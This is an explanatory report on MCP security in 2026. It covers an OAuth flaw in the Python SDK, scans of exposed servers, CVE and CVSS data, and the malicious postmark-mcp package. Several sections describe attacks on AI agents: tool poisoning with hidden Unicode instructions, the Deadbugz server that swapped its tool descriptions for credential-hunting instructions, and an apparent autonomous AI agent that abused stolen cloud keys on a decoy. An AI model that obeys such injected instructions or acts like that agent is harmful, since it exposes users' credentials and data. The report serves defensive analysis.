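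PKCE is an OAuth protection against stolen codes. The client generates a random value at the start of the login and sends it only when it exchanges the code, so a thief who has just the code cannot use it. Here the client sent the attacker both the value and the code. The SDK also compared the name of the service that answered the login with the name it had discovered earlier, but false details would pass this check if they named the real service and changed only the token endpoint.

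The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw, used stolen credentials in a test to obtain a valid token from the real login service. The token had all of the application's permissions. The Hacker News names no victims.

The standard for these login details already contained the missing rule, which requires the issuer (the login service's name for itself) to match the service the client set out to contact. The researcher felixbillieres, who had described the same weakness online by March 2026, quotes this requirement. The maintainers closed that researcher's report as a duplicate of an earlier one. The fix came out on 7 September, about six months after the weakness became public.

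According to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 already made this check on the usual route but skipped it for older servers that do not publish the document in step 2. A hostile server could therefore avoid the check by not publishing the document. In the 1.x series, the flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1.

### Affected clients and the two severity scores

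The flaw affects applications that use the SDK as a client over HTTP and let it handle login. They are at risk if they hold credentials for a real service and can connect to a server that somebody else controls. It does not affect MCP servers, STDIO clients or applications that attach their own tokens.

The SDK handles logins through components called providers. The right repair depends on which one an application uses:

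| Provider | Score | What to do besides updating |
|---|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | 6.5 | Clear stored registrations once |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | 7.5 | Name the issuer in the settings |
| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | 7.5 | Name the issuer in the settings |
| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, outdated | None given | Switch to one of the two above |

`OAuthClientProvider` has a lower score because a person must start the sign-in, while the two with the higher score log in without anyone present to run automatic jobs, such as a nightly report. Under CVSS 3.1, that difference alone lowers the score of a flaw that only discloses data from 7.5 to 6.5.

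Updating alone does not protect the automatic jobs. An attacker's login service can name itself as the issuer, so checking the name for consistency does not reveal the attack. With `OAuthClientProvider`, the updated client records which service each registration belongs to and creates a new registration with an unfamiliar service rather than sending it the old secret. An automatic job uses credentials supplied by a developer, and the SDK cannot determine which service they belong to unless the developer specifies it in the new `issuer` setting.

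This was hard to tell from the release notes, which listed the issuer checks under changes in behaviour and said the new warning about a missing issuer "mostly matters if your tests turn warnings into errors". The security advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, states plainly that for these two providers "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". In the 1.x series, Python hides this type of warning by default, so a team could install 1.30.0, see no message and remain vulnerable. Version 3.0 will make the setting compulsory.

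The two automatic providers have the same score, but theft does less lasting harm with `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* warns that a stolen client secret lets an attacker log in silently until the owner replaces it. `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` keeps its private key on the client and sends a short-lived signed statement, which expires after five minutes in the project's sample code. An attacker who captures the statement must use it before it expires, although an access token obtained in that time may last longer.

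### Redirects, schemas and a server that waited

The September releases also closed two simpler ways for a server to misuse its client. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) describes a flaw in which the SDK followed redirects to any host and sent that host the client's custom headers, including any API key a developer had put in them. With some types of redirect, the client also sent the content of the request.

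The other flaw is a form of server-side request forgery in which a hostile MCP server attacks the client. An MCP server can publish a schema for a tool's results, and the client checks each result against it. A schema can refer to another document by its address, and the SDK fetched such documents automatically. A hostile server could therefore make the client request an address inside the user's private network or open a file on the user's disk. Fixed versions follow references only within the schema.

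Software updates do not help when a hostile server uses the protocol as designed and targets the model. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) reports such a campaign, Deadbugz, in which attackers placed a malicious MCP server in several software projects. The server offered two harmless tools. After three tool calls, it replaced its tool descriptions with instructions to search for cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give remote access to other machines.

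The method closely resembles the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes. Deadbugz is evidence that attackers now use delayed tool poisoning outside the laboratory.

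## Measuring MCP servers on the public internet

Scans of code repositories find mistakes in MCP servers, but they can't show which servers are running, who can reach them or whether they require a login. Researchers have to contact live servers to find that out. Several did so in 2026, and their totals range from 640 to more than 21,000 servers.

The totals differ partly because they count different things. A server is reachable if it answers a message from the internet, and open if a stranger can also list or use its tools without credentials. It is counted as vulnerable if there is evidence of a flaw, which may be a successful test or just an old version number. It is exploited if someone has broken into it, which scans almost never show.

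### How Padilla found and tested servers

*Exposed by Design* goes further than the other studies because Padilla tested what the servers do as well as counting them. The work ran in five steps:

1. **Collect addresses.** A program called Petrel searched eleven sources: public logs of website certificates, four sites where developers publish code (GitHub, Hugging Face, npm and PyPI), three MCP directories and three search engines for internet-connected machines.
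2. **Confirm the servers.** Petrel sent each address the `initialize` request that opens an MCP session. It confirmed a server only if the reply was successful and included a protocol version and a list of features.
3. **Test them.** A second program, Corvus, has 34 test modules. Thirteen examine only what a server declares about itself. The other 21 send it further requests, for example tool calls with text that a careless server would run as a command. Padilla left out the tests that try to overload a server.
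4. **Review the findings.** Corvus gave each finding a confidence score out of 100, and Padilla checked those of 70 or more by hand. For the more serious ones, Padilla also ran a separate proof of concept against the live server.
5. **Tell the maintainers.** Padilla reported confirmed flaws as GitHub security advisories and gave maintainers 90 days before publication.

Padilla carried out the first two steps four times in July 2026:

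| Date | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers | Servers rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 | Not recorded |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 17 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 41 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 35 |

The four runs confirmed 640 distinct servers. Corvus fully tested 414 of them. The rest rejected its messages, sent malformed replies or had gone offline. The tests led to 68 advisories, 19 of which were public when Padilla wrote. Each advisory covers a software package, so it can apply to several servers.

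The number of confirmed servers more than tripled between the second and third runs, while the number of candidates rose by only 13%. MCP adoption can't have grown that fast in three days. Either the scanner changed or many servers answer only some of the time, and both possibilities affect how to interpret Padilla's later claims about servers disappearing.

### How many servers lack a login

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Elsewhere in the study, Padilla presents this figure as the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla reports how many servers accepted tool calls without any credential only for the third run, where 106 of 464 (23%) did. Some of the others may also be open in practice, because Padilla often found tokens that were empty or easy to guess.

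The 91.8% figure also overstates the share of servers without OAuth. A server that demands credentials before it answers `initialize` fails the second step, so Corvus never tested it. The 414 servers therefore exclude many of the best-protected ones. The size of the error depends on how many of the unconfirmed candidates were protected MCP servers rather than ordinary websites.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidates from the search engines FOFA and Shodan and sent each an MCP handshake. They kept any server that gave a properly formed MCP reply, and recorded how it handled authentication. This left 7,973 servers, including thousands that required a login. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

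Two other figures come from different populations. Aleinikov (2026) gives the newest, from December, in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, but this source is one engineer's blog post. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a census of 14,353 servers, checked for risky settings such as disabled authentication or listening on every network interface. Its figure is corrected for false alarms, since only 71% of these findings were real.

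| Study | Servers | What they lacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla, tested servers | 414 | OAuth | 91.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | OAuth | 69.6% |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 | Any authentication | 53% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Any authentication | 40.6% |
| Padilla, third run | 464 | Any credential for tool calls | 23% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 | Safe network and login settings | 6.8% |

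The last figure is low partly because the census includes servers that people run on their own machines and that have no remote address. The gap between 40.6% and 23% is harder to explain, because Padilla's method favoured open servers and should have produced the higher number. Padilla counted servers that let a stranger use a tool, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted those that exposed their tool interface without a login. Some servers list their tools to anyone but require a token to run them.

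The 40.6% figure is serious, and it is the best available for servers that search engines can find because it comes from a large sample with a checked error rate. Zhou and colleagues partly blame how quickly the protocol changed. The first version, in November 2024, did not require a login for remote servers, and the rules on OAuth were added in stages over the following year.

### What an open server gives away

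Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and seemed to hold nothing sensitive. One belonged to a company's customer management system, which the owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-61510.

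The whole population is probably similar, with many harmless servers and a few that could do real damage to a business. The share of open servers is therefore a poor measure of total harm. Estimating harm would require knowing what each tool connects to, which a scan usually can't reveal without using the tool.

### Flaws in servers that do use OAuth

A login system can have flaws of its own. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common was in dynamic client registration, a feature that lets a new application introduce itself to a login service without an administrator's approval. It saves work, because MCP users connect with many different applications. On 114 of the 119 servers, it also allowed this attack:

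1. The attacker registers an application and gives their own website as the address to which the service should send login results.
2. The service accepts the address and issues an application identifier.
3. The attacker uses the identifier to build a link to the genuine login page and persuades a user to open it.
4. The user approves the request, and the service sends the one-time authorization code to the attacker's website.
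5. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the victim's account through the MCP server.

PKCE doesn't stop this because the attacker started the login and so knows the random value that goes with the code. Users could notice the attack if the approval page showed the destination address, but 72 of the servers didn't show it properly.

Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth, kept the 1,118 that advertised open registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. The removed servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be more secure. The 119 therefore can't be used to estimate how common the registration flaw is among OAuth servers in general. Nine of the findings received CVE numbers, although Padilla's comparison of earlier work lists this study as having disclosed nothing.

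### The 687 shell tools

Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 "tool instances" that offer shell execution (running operating system commands) and reports that none required authentication. One server can offer several such tools, so the critical rating, which Padilla equates with unauthenticated shell execution, is a better guide to the number of machines at risk. In the third run, 41 of 464 servers (about 9%) received that rating.

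Both counts depend heavily on tools' names and descriptions. A tool called `run_command` probably runs commands, but it may be a dummy or reject callers without a token. Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so the study doesn't establish how many of the 687 would have given an attacker control.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports the same number for a different measurement. The match may be a coincidence, and neither figure confirms the other. In April 2026, Censys put 687 of 12,520 services in a category called system control, which covers command execution, process management and similar functions. Only about 90 advertised a tool explicitly named for running commands.

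Censys also warns that some of these servers are decoys. One, labeled as a corporate production server, offered database settings and API keys on 18 machines. The keys did not look genuine, and Censys thinks the server was most likely a decoy or an invented test installation.

### Findings by type

Corvus sorts its findings into the categories of the MCP Security Top 10, a list that Padilla devised. The list has no connection with the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes well-known lists of software risks. The counts below can overlap.

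| Type of finding | Servers affected, out of 414 |
|---|---|
| Authentication weaknesses | 380 |
| Malformed messages accepted | 52 |
| Tool poisoning | 47 |
| Command injection, including SQL injection | 38 |
| Checks on tool arguments bypassed | 31 |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 |
| Manipulated file or resource addresses | 24 |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 |
| Exposed tokens | 18 |
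| Signs of supply-chain risk | 14 |

The first row counts the same 380 servers without OAuth. The other rows are mostly raw results from the program, and Padilla asks readers to treat them as estimates because nobody has measured how often each module is wrong. The 68 advisories are more reliable because they passed a manual check, though only one person did it.

Counts of tool poisoning most clearly call for caution. Padilla reports it in 47 servers, 11% of those tested, while *Same Name, Different Server* found none in 14,353. Part of the difference comes from what Corvus accepts as evidence. One of its tests hides a fake tool definition in an argument and flags the server if the definition appears in any later reply, so a harmless tool that repeats its input could trigger it. The count of zero may be too low, because a server that changes its descriptions later, as in the Deadbugz campaign,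 could pass a scan of the initial ones.

Results from other scanners differ just as widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study in which existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers risky, a result the study treated as unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

### Evidence from response times

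Padilla confirmed some flaws from how a server behaved, without seeing any secret data. A tool on the `epwforge` server fetched any web address it received. When Padilla gave it the address of Amazon's cloud metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for other requests. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and that cloud credentials were therefore accessible.

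The 12-second delay is good evidence that the tool tried to connect to the address, which is enough to call it server-side request forgery. The metadata service normally answers in a fraction of a second, so the delay looks more like a timeout than a successful connection. Even a successful connection might not have produced credentials, because the newer version of the service requires a token first. The maintainer's fix, a list of approved websites, was still worth making.

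The evidence for SQL injection in `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, which searches a collection of documents, is stronger. When Padilla added an always-true condition to a search, the server returned a much larger reply than before. The reply should not have grown if the server had treated the text as an ordinary search term. The maintainer has released a patch.

### Servers that disappeared in three days

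Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the fourth, three days later. Padilla reads this as a sign that developers put MCP servers online for brief experiments, without the care they would give a permanent service.

That is probably true of many servers, but the scanner also seems to have missed some that still existed. The fourth run found only 25 servers that the third had not. If 193 had really gone and 25 had replaced them, the population would have shrunk by more than a third in three days, during a year of rapid growth. Petrel timed out connections after ten seconds, so a hosted server that was restarting, or one on a sleeping laptop, would count as missing. A server that moved to a new address would count as one missing server and one new one.

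The servers rated critical were more stable, with only 9 of 41 going missing. Padilla suggests they support work close to production. Decoys could produce the same pattern, since their owners give them dangerous-looking tools and keep them online.

Short-lived servers give attackers less time, but their flaws are also harder to report and repair. By the time a researcher writes to the owner, the server may be gone, and the same faulty code may be running at another address. Padilla found that some maintainers fixed a flaw within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned projects that were still running on the internet.

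### Testing strangers' servers without permission

Padilla tested the servers without their owners' consent. Padilla justifies this by saying that the servers were public, the tests did as little as possible, and maintainers heard about confirmed flaws before anyone else. Corvus opened at most three connections at a time to shared hosting platforms and one to standalone addresses. Padilla writes that all the tested servers were reachable without authentication, although 34 of the 414 used OAuth. Those 34 presumably answered the handshake before asking for a login.

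A missing login isn't permission to test a server, though, because the owner may have forgotten to add one. The tests also carried a risk that Padilla could not fully control. Corvus sent hostile text to every tool a server offered, and calling a tool may send an email or delete a record. When the ToFu researchers ran similar tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, but that happened on their own machine. In the SQL injection case, the test worked only because a stranger's server sent Padilla more data than it should have, although Padilla neither read nor kept the data.

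Other researchers set stricter limits on their testing. Censys read lists of tools but didn't run any. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts, avoided calling sensitive tools at scale and stopped before taking over any real account. These restrictions limited what they could learn. For example, Censys can't tell a working command tool from a dummy.

Many of the flaws Padilla describes could have been tested more safely on a copy the researcher installed, because the advisories concern packages with public code. Testing a live server is necessary only to learn how its owner has configured it, and a handshake and a list of tools are often enough for that.

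### Why the totals differ

Censys began scanning for MCP on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services, and by 6 May it had found more than 21,000. Most of that rise reflects the time a new scanner needs to cover the internet, rather than growing adoption. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg had earlier found 1,862 servers through Shodan and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without requiring a login.

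Censys counts services, and a single machine can run many. The 12,520 services shared 8,758 internet addresses, and one address had 177. More than 40% offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service, which means many were copies of the same product. All 12,520 let anyone open a session, so the count leaves out servers that require a login first.

Padilla's 640 servers are a small and unusual sample of this population. Padilla drew heavily on directories and developer sites, which list servers that people want others to find. A scan of every internet address is more likely to find a forgotten company server.

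The search method also affects where the servers appear to be hosted. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) measures how concentrated MCP hosting is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each network's squared share of the servers. An index of 1 means that one network hosts everything. The study reports 0.736, which is possible only if a single network hosts well over half of the servers. Censys's published hosting figures give an index below 0.05, with Amazon's two networks together hosting 22% of the servers. One likely reason for the difference is that many public servers sit behind a content delivery network that relays their traffic, so a scan of IP addresses alone can easily miss them. Zhou and colleagues list the same problem among their limitations.

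### Exposure of agent frameworks

Agent frameworks and related AI software have a larger presence on the internet than MCP servers. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys's count for 44 products rose from 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. An earlier Censys preview put the total above 294,000, so even one company's count can shift noticeably between versions. In the preview, Langflow had grown by 169% in nine months and LiteLLM by 97%.

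n8n accounts for 113,926 of the addresses. The often-repeated statement that three quarters of n8n servers have a critical flaw needs some unpacking. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, explains that Censys could read the version number on 89% of them. Of those, 76% ran a version affected by at least one flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more. That gives about 77,000 servers, the figure in Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, or 68% of all n8n servers in the count.

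Those 77,000 servers are reachable and out of date, but Sabin notes that the findings don't establish whether they are exploitable. The total number of n8n instances is also uncertain. In May, the AI agent that Unit 42 investigated found 647,017 listed on another search engine, nearly six times Censys's July count.

OpenClaw grew faster than any of them. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, and six days later Censys found two panels on the internet. By 7 April there were 85,478. The October report gives about 54,000, so exposure can also fall quickly.

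Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers an earlier count by the security company SecurityScorecard. The company found 40,214 reachable instances and considered 12,812 of them open to remote code execution. It also linked 549 to "prior breach activity", but that link doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

### From exposure to attacks

Most of the evidence that attackers are looking for these systems comes from decoys. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports on a year of data from Amazon Web Services (AWS) decoys. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80% over the same period. Like the Langflow decoy data, these figures measure attackers'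 interest and don't include any real victims.

One visitor to a decoy MCP server found a tool that supplied cloud credentials and tried them in less than ten seconds. Over the next 12.7 minutes, it carried out 94 actions, including a survey of the account's storage and users, without a syntax error. AWS has moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent.

Attackers target small sites as well as large companies. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host with a few low-traffic sites and found strangers searching it for MCP servers. On the AWS network, the median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software was 107 minutes in 2026, down from 19.5 hours in 2024. Somebody is likely to find an open server even if a developer puts it online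 only for an afternoon's test.

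## What CVE records and severity scores capture

Internet scans count publicly reachable servers. CVE records list known flaws in a common format, so researchers often use them to study what goes wrong in a type of software. He et al. did this for MCP. Their dataset has problems that can affect anyone who draws conclusions from CVE records.

### From 119 records to 24

He and colleagues searched the CVE database for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026, then narrowed the results:

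| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | | 119 |
| Remove duplicates and reserved or rejected numbers | 11 | 108 |
| Remove records about something else called MCP | 72 | 36 |
| Remove records that mention the protocol only in passing | 8 | 28 |
| Remove incomplete or unconfirmed records | 4 | 24 |

Most of the work was sorting out unrelated uses of the acronym "MCP", which also appears in records about chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control systems and healthcare. Two thirds of the valid records had nothing to do with AI.

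To check the filter, two researchers reviewed 30 of the excluded records and agreed on 29 (96.7%). They did not review the records that He and colleagues kept, one of which was included by mistake. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) describes a flaw in a Linux audio driver called `nvhdmi-mcp`, where two entries copied into the wrong places made the driver try to use data it had not yet set up. The dataset lists this as an MCP server flaw of type "Other", so it contains at most 23 flaws in MCP software.

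The dataset also leaves out some of the best-known MCP flaws. He and colleagues write that they kept all known high-severity MCP cases from public advisories, and they cite work on the flaws in `mcp-remote` (CVE-2025-6514) and MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596). Neither flaw is among the 24 in the dataset, although both score above 9 and affect products with MCP in their names. The dataset includes the DNS rebinding flaw in the TypeScript SDK but not the matching one in the Python SDK. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) lists three more MCP flaws with 2025 CVE numbers that are missing from the dataset.

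The dataset has so few records that six omissions and one wrong inclusion can noticeably change any percentage. He and colleagues describe it as an early snapshot and maintain a longer version online.

### What the 24 records contain

An appendix to the study labels each record by type and component, which allows a count of both together:

| Type of flaw | Servers | Clients | SDKs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
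| Command injection | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| DNS rebinding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorized access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Other types, one record each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 11 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

He et al. label eight of the 13 client and SDK records in their dataset as command injection or remote code execution, compared with three of the 11 server records. This contradicts their statement that flaws in clients and SDKs tend to involve access rights, built-in passwords, DNS rebinding or web page content. A team that checks only its servers would miss most of the flaws in this dataset that run an attacker's code.

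Two of the client records concern Orval, a tool that generates program code from a description of a web service. In one, CVE-2026-22785, Orval copied a summary from the description into the new code without neutralising special characters. A developer who used a stranger's description could run the stranger's code just by generating the program. In Dive, a desktop application that manages MCP servers, a link could add a new server to the configuration without properly asking the user.

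He and colleagues also assign root causes, which can overlap. They found insufficient input checking in 18 records, inadequate access control in four and gaps in the protocol in three. They conclude that the concentration of flaws reflects missing security requirements in the MCP specification rather than isolated developer error. Their labels give little support for this, since only an eighth of the records are labelled as having a protocol gap. A stricter specification might still have prevented some of the other mistakes, but a count of root causes can't test that.

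The study rates 14 records critical, seven high, two medium and one low, so 87.5% are critical or high. Three of the critical records cover the flaws in Anthropic's Git server. GitHub rated those three medium when it issued them, and using its ratings lowers the share to 75%. Finders may also be more likely to request a CVE number for a serious flaw than for a minor one, which would raise the share in any collection of CVE records.

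The dates are the weakest part of the dataset. For 20 of the 24 records, the sources gave only a year, which the researchers' software converted to 1 January, so the timeline shows 14 flaws in January 2025. He and colleagues warn readers about this, but then describe seven flaws in January 2026 as the next clear burst, even though at least six of those dates come from the same default. More exact dates are available. For example, the official record of the Linux audio flaw gives its publication time to the millisecond.

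### One study with 67 new numbers

Three months after the dataset's cut-off, Sun and colleagues reported that their scanner, VIPER-MCP, had led to 67 CVE numbers, nearly three times the dataset's 24. If those records were added to the dataset, about three quarters of the combined collection would come from one scanner. VIPER-MCP looks for only three types of flaw, so those flaws would dominate the collection even if missing logins were far more common in real servers.

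The same study confirmed 106 flaws, so 39 had no CVE number when the study was published. A delay in assigning a number, or a numbering authority's decision not to assign one, can keep a confirmed flaw out of every dataset built from CVE records.

The number of records also depends on how authorities divide flaws. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number, while flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers. If a fix is incomplete, the authority may assign a new number or keep the old one. LangChain's serialization flaw has one number for 12 vulnerable uses of the library, whereas the three flaws in Anthropic's Git server each have their own.

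### How a severity score works

CVSS scores look more precise than counts because they come from a formula. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* define the base score, the part that describes the flaw itself, as a combination of exploitability and impact. For a flaw that anyone on the network can use to take over a server completely, the calculation is:

1. **Exploitability.** The attacker works over the network (0.85), the attack is simple (0.77), and it needs no account (0.85) and no action from a user (0.85). The formula multiplies these values by 8.22, which gives 3.89.
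2. **Damage.** The attacker can read everything, change everything and shut the server down. Each of these counts as a "high" loss, with a value of 0.56. The formula combines them as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.915.
3. **Impact.** Multiplying 0.915 by 6.42 gives 5.87.
4. **Score.** The sum of 3.89 and 5.87 is 9.76, and CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

This calculation assumes that the damage stays within the vulnerable software's own area of control. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, defines a setting for this called Scope. If the flaw lets an attacker harm a separate system, such as a database behind an MCP server, the scorer sets Scope to "changed", and a different formula gives an impact of 6.05. Adding 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08 produces 10.73, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

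| Damage from the same easy network attack | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Total loss of confidentiality only | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Limited loss of confidentiality only | 5.3 | 5.8 |

At the top of the scale, a vulnerability that compromises a server and the systems behind it scores 0.2 points higher than one that compromises the server alone. Scope has only two settings, so reaching one connected database affects the score as much as reaching 50 databases and an administrator's cloud account. Each of the three types of damage is rated none, low or high, and full control of a single machine already rates high on all three types.

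This is partly intentional. FIRST defines the base score as describing qualities of a flaw that stay the same for every user, so each customer has to work out what an intruder would gain.

CVSS 4.0 replaces Scope with two sets of damage ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for other affected systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4.0 specification, calls the latter "subsequent systems". A flaw that gives an unauthenticated attacker total control of a server scores 9.3 if no other system is damaged and 10.0 if connected systems are damaged equally. That 0.7-point gap is up from 0.2 in the previous version, and the separate ratings show where the damage falls. Version 4.0 still doesn't count how many systems are affected, so a flaw can reach the maximum score with a single connected database.

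Scorers also have to decide which system is which, and GitHub and VulnCheck disagreed about this for the two Git servers.

An organisation can adjust a score for its own installation. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score assumes the worst case for anything the organisation has not specified, so most adjustments lower it. Adjustments can therefore move an isolated test server down the repair list, but they can do little to raise a server with powerful credentials above the many others that already score 9.8.

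### Settings and permissions without a CVE

Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should not treat a change to default settings as a vulnerability if the change is well documented or commonly understood and an authorized user makes it. An operator who turns off the login on a database's MCP server, or gives a support agent an administrator's cloud key, may therefore expose sensitive systems without creating a vulnerability that qualifies for a CVE record. Most of the open servers that internet scans find are probably open because of configuration choices like these.

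Insecure defaults are different because the developer chose them. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, a collection of records about insecure defaults, includes the Python SDK's DNS rebinding flaw. According to the flaw's description, MCP's security advice already recommended against running a local HTTP server without authentication, but the flaw still received a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should accept that a vulnerability existed if the supplier changes a default to remove it, as the SDK's maintainers had done.

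Software that was never publicly available should not receive a CVE number. If a company writes its own MCP server for its customer database, a flaw in that server will normally have no CVE record, however much data the flaw exposes. A company that relies on CVE alerts will therefore not be warned about flaws in the MCP servers it built itself, some of which may hold its most valuable credentials.

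Tools that are meant to run commands are hard to fit into the CVE system, because a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it lets someone violate a security policy.

### Tool poisoning and prompt injection

An attacker who writes an MCP server can poison a tool's description without needing a bug in the server. Rashidi tested eight ways to place hostile instructions in the information that a server sends to a client, including tool names, descriptions and error messages. All eight reached the model, and four got past a filter that searched for suspicious phrases.

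One of the four was also invisible to the user because it used a block of Unicode characters that most programs don't display. The approval window showed a harmless description, while the model also received the hidden text. In the test, the client never had to ask for approval again, even after the server changed an approved tool. Rashidi got the same results with three independently written Python server libraries and concludes that the weakness is in the protocol rather than in one product.

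The CVE Program requires authorities to assign one CVE ID for all products affected by a problem in a shared specification if there is no secure way to use that specification. Otherwise, each product that fails to use it securely must get its own ID. Tool poisoning seems to fit the second case better, because a client could display hidden characters and ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. An authority could then assign IDs to clients that fail to do this, but no single record would cover tool poisoning as a whole.

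In the dispute over STDIO commands, numbering authorities gave separate CVE numbers to Flowise, LiteLLM and other products, as CVE rules require if MCP itself can be used safely.

Prompt injection can receive a CVE number when it causes harm in a particular product. Rashidi lists CVE-2026-13341, in which hidden instructions made the MCP server for Kong Konnect, an API management service, send requests that its user had not intended. Rashidi also lists CVE-2025-52573, which affects a server that controls a simulated iPhone. Injected text could end up in an operating system command, so the developer also had an ordinary code flaw to fix. The CWE catalogue has a type, CWE-1427, for software that puts untrusted text into a model's prompt without neutralising it. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, under this type.

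The CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities to refuse a CVE number solely because the technology is AI. If an authority can't decide whether to assign a number after a reasonable effort, it should assign one. A working group has drafted guidance on AI flaws, including prompt injection. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the program, the group found that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models.

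### The postmark-mcp package

Software written to do harm is not a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. If someone makes a legitimate product malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, a CVE Numbering Authority may assign a CVE ID but doesn't have to.

The `postmark-mcp` package falls between these two descriptions. The developers of Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications, had published code for an MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the package worked properly for 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, the publisher added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address they controlled.

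The AI application had no way to detect this, because the tool sent each email as requested and reported success. Password resets, invoices and internal memos could pass through such a tool. Postmark said in a statement quoted in The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* that it had no connection with the package and had not yet released its own server on npm.

Koi estimates that the attacker received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and dates the upload to 15 September 2025, only 11 days before the discovery became public. Downloads also overstate the number of users, so there may have been far fewer victims, but no public count exists.

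Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions &gt;=1.0.16* (2025) lists no CVE number for the package, although it marks the threat as attacked. A company that checks its software only against CVE records would have missed it. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove installed copies, and there was no corrected version to install.

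### CVE volume in 2026

The number of CVE records rose sharply in 2026. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) counts 10,536 new records in August, nearly three times as many as in August 2025. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) had predicted only 5,499 for that month, and that forecast was already well above one from February. The 47,236 records from March to August exceeded the February forecast for the entire year.

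AI-assisted discovery is one likely reason. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026). Some participants had seen incoming reports increase tenfold or more. Many of these reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some mentioned files and functions that did not exist. Participants also noticed that weak reports had become better written, so staff took longer to recognise them. The organisers treated their survey of participants as a trial, and it can't show how common these experiences are.

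A rise in reports does not lead directly to an equal rise in records, because people still have to confirm each flaw and coordinate with the supplier. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security examined publication data from individual numbering authorities and saw signs of recent growth, but warned against relying on anecdotes. Several participants found AI useful for reproducing flaws and drafting records, but for most teams the extra work was still greater than the time saved.

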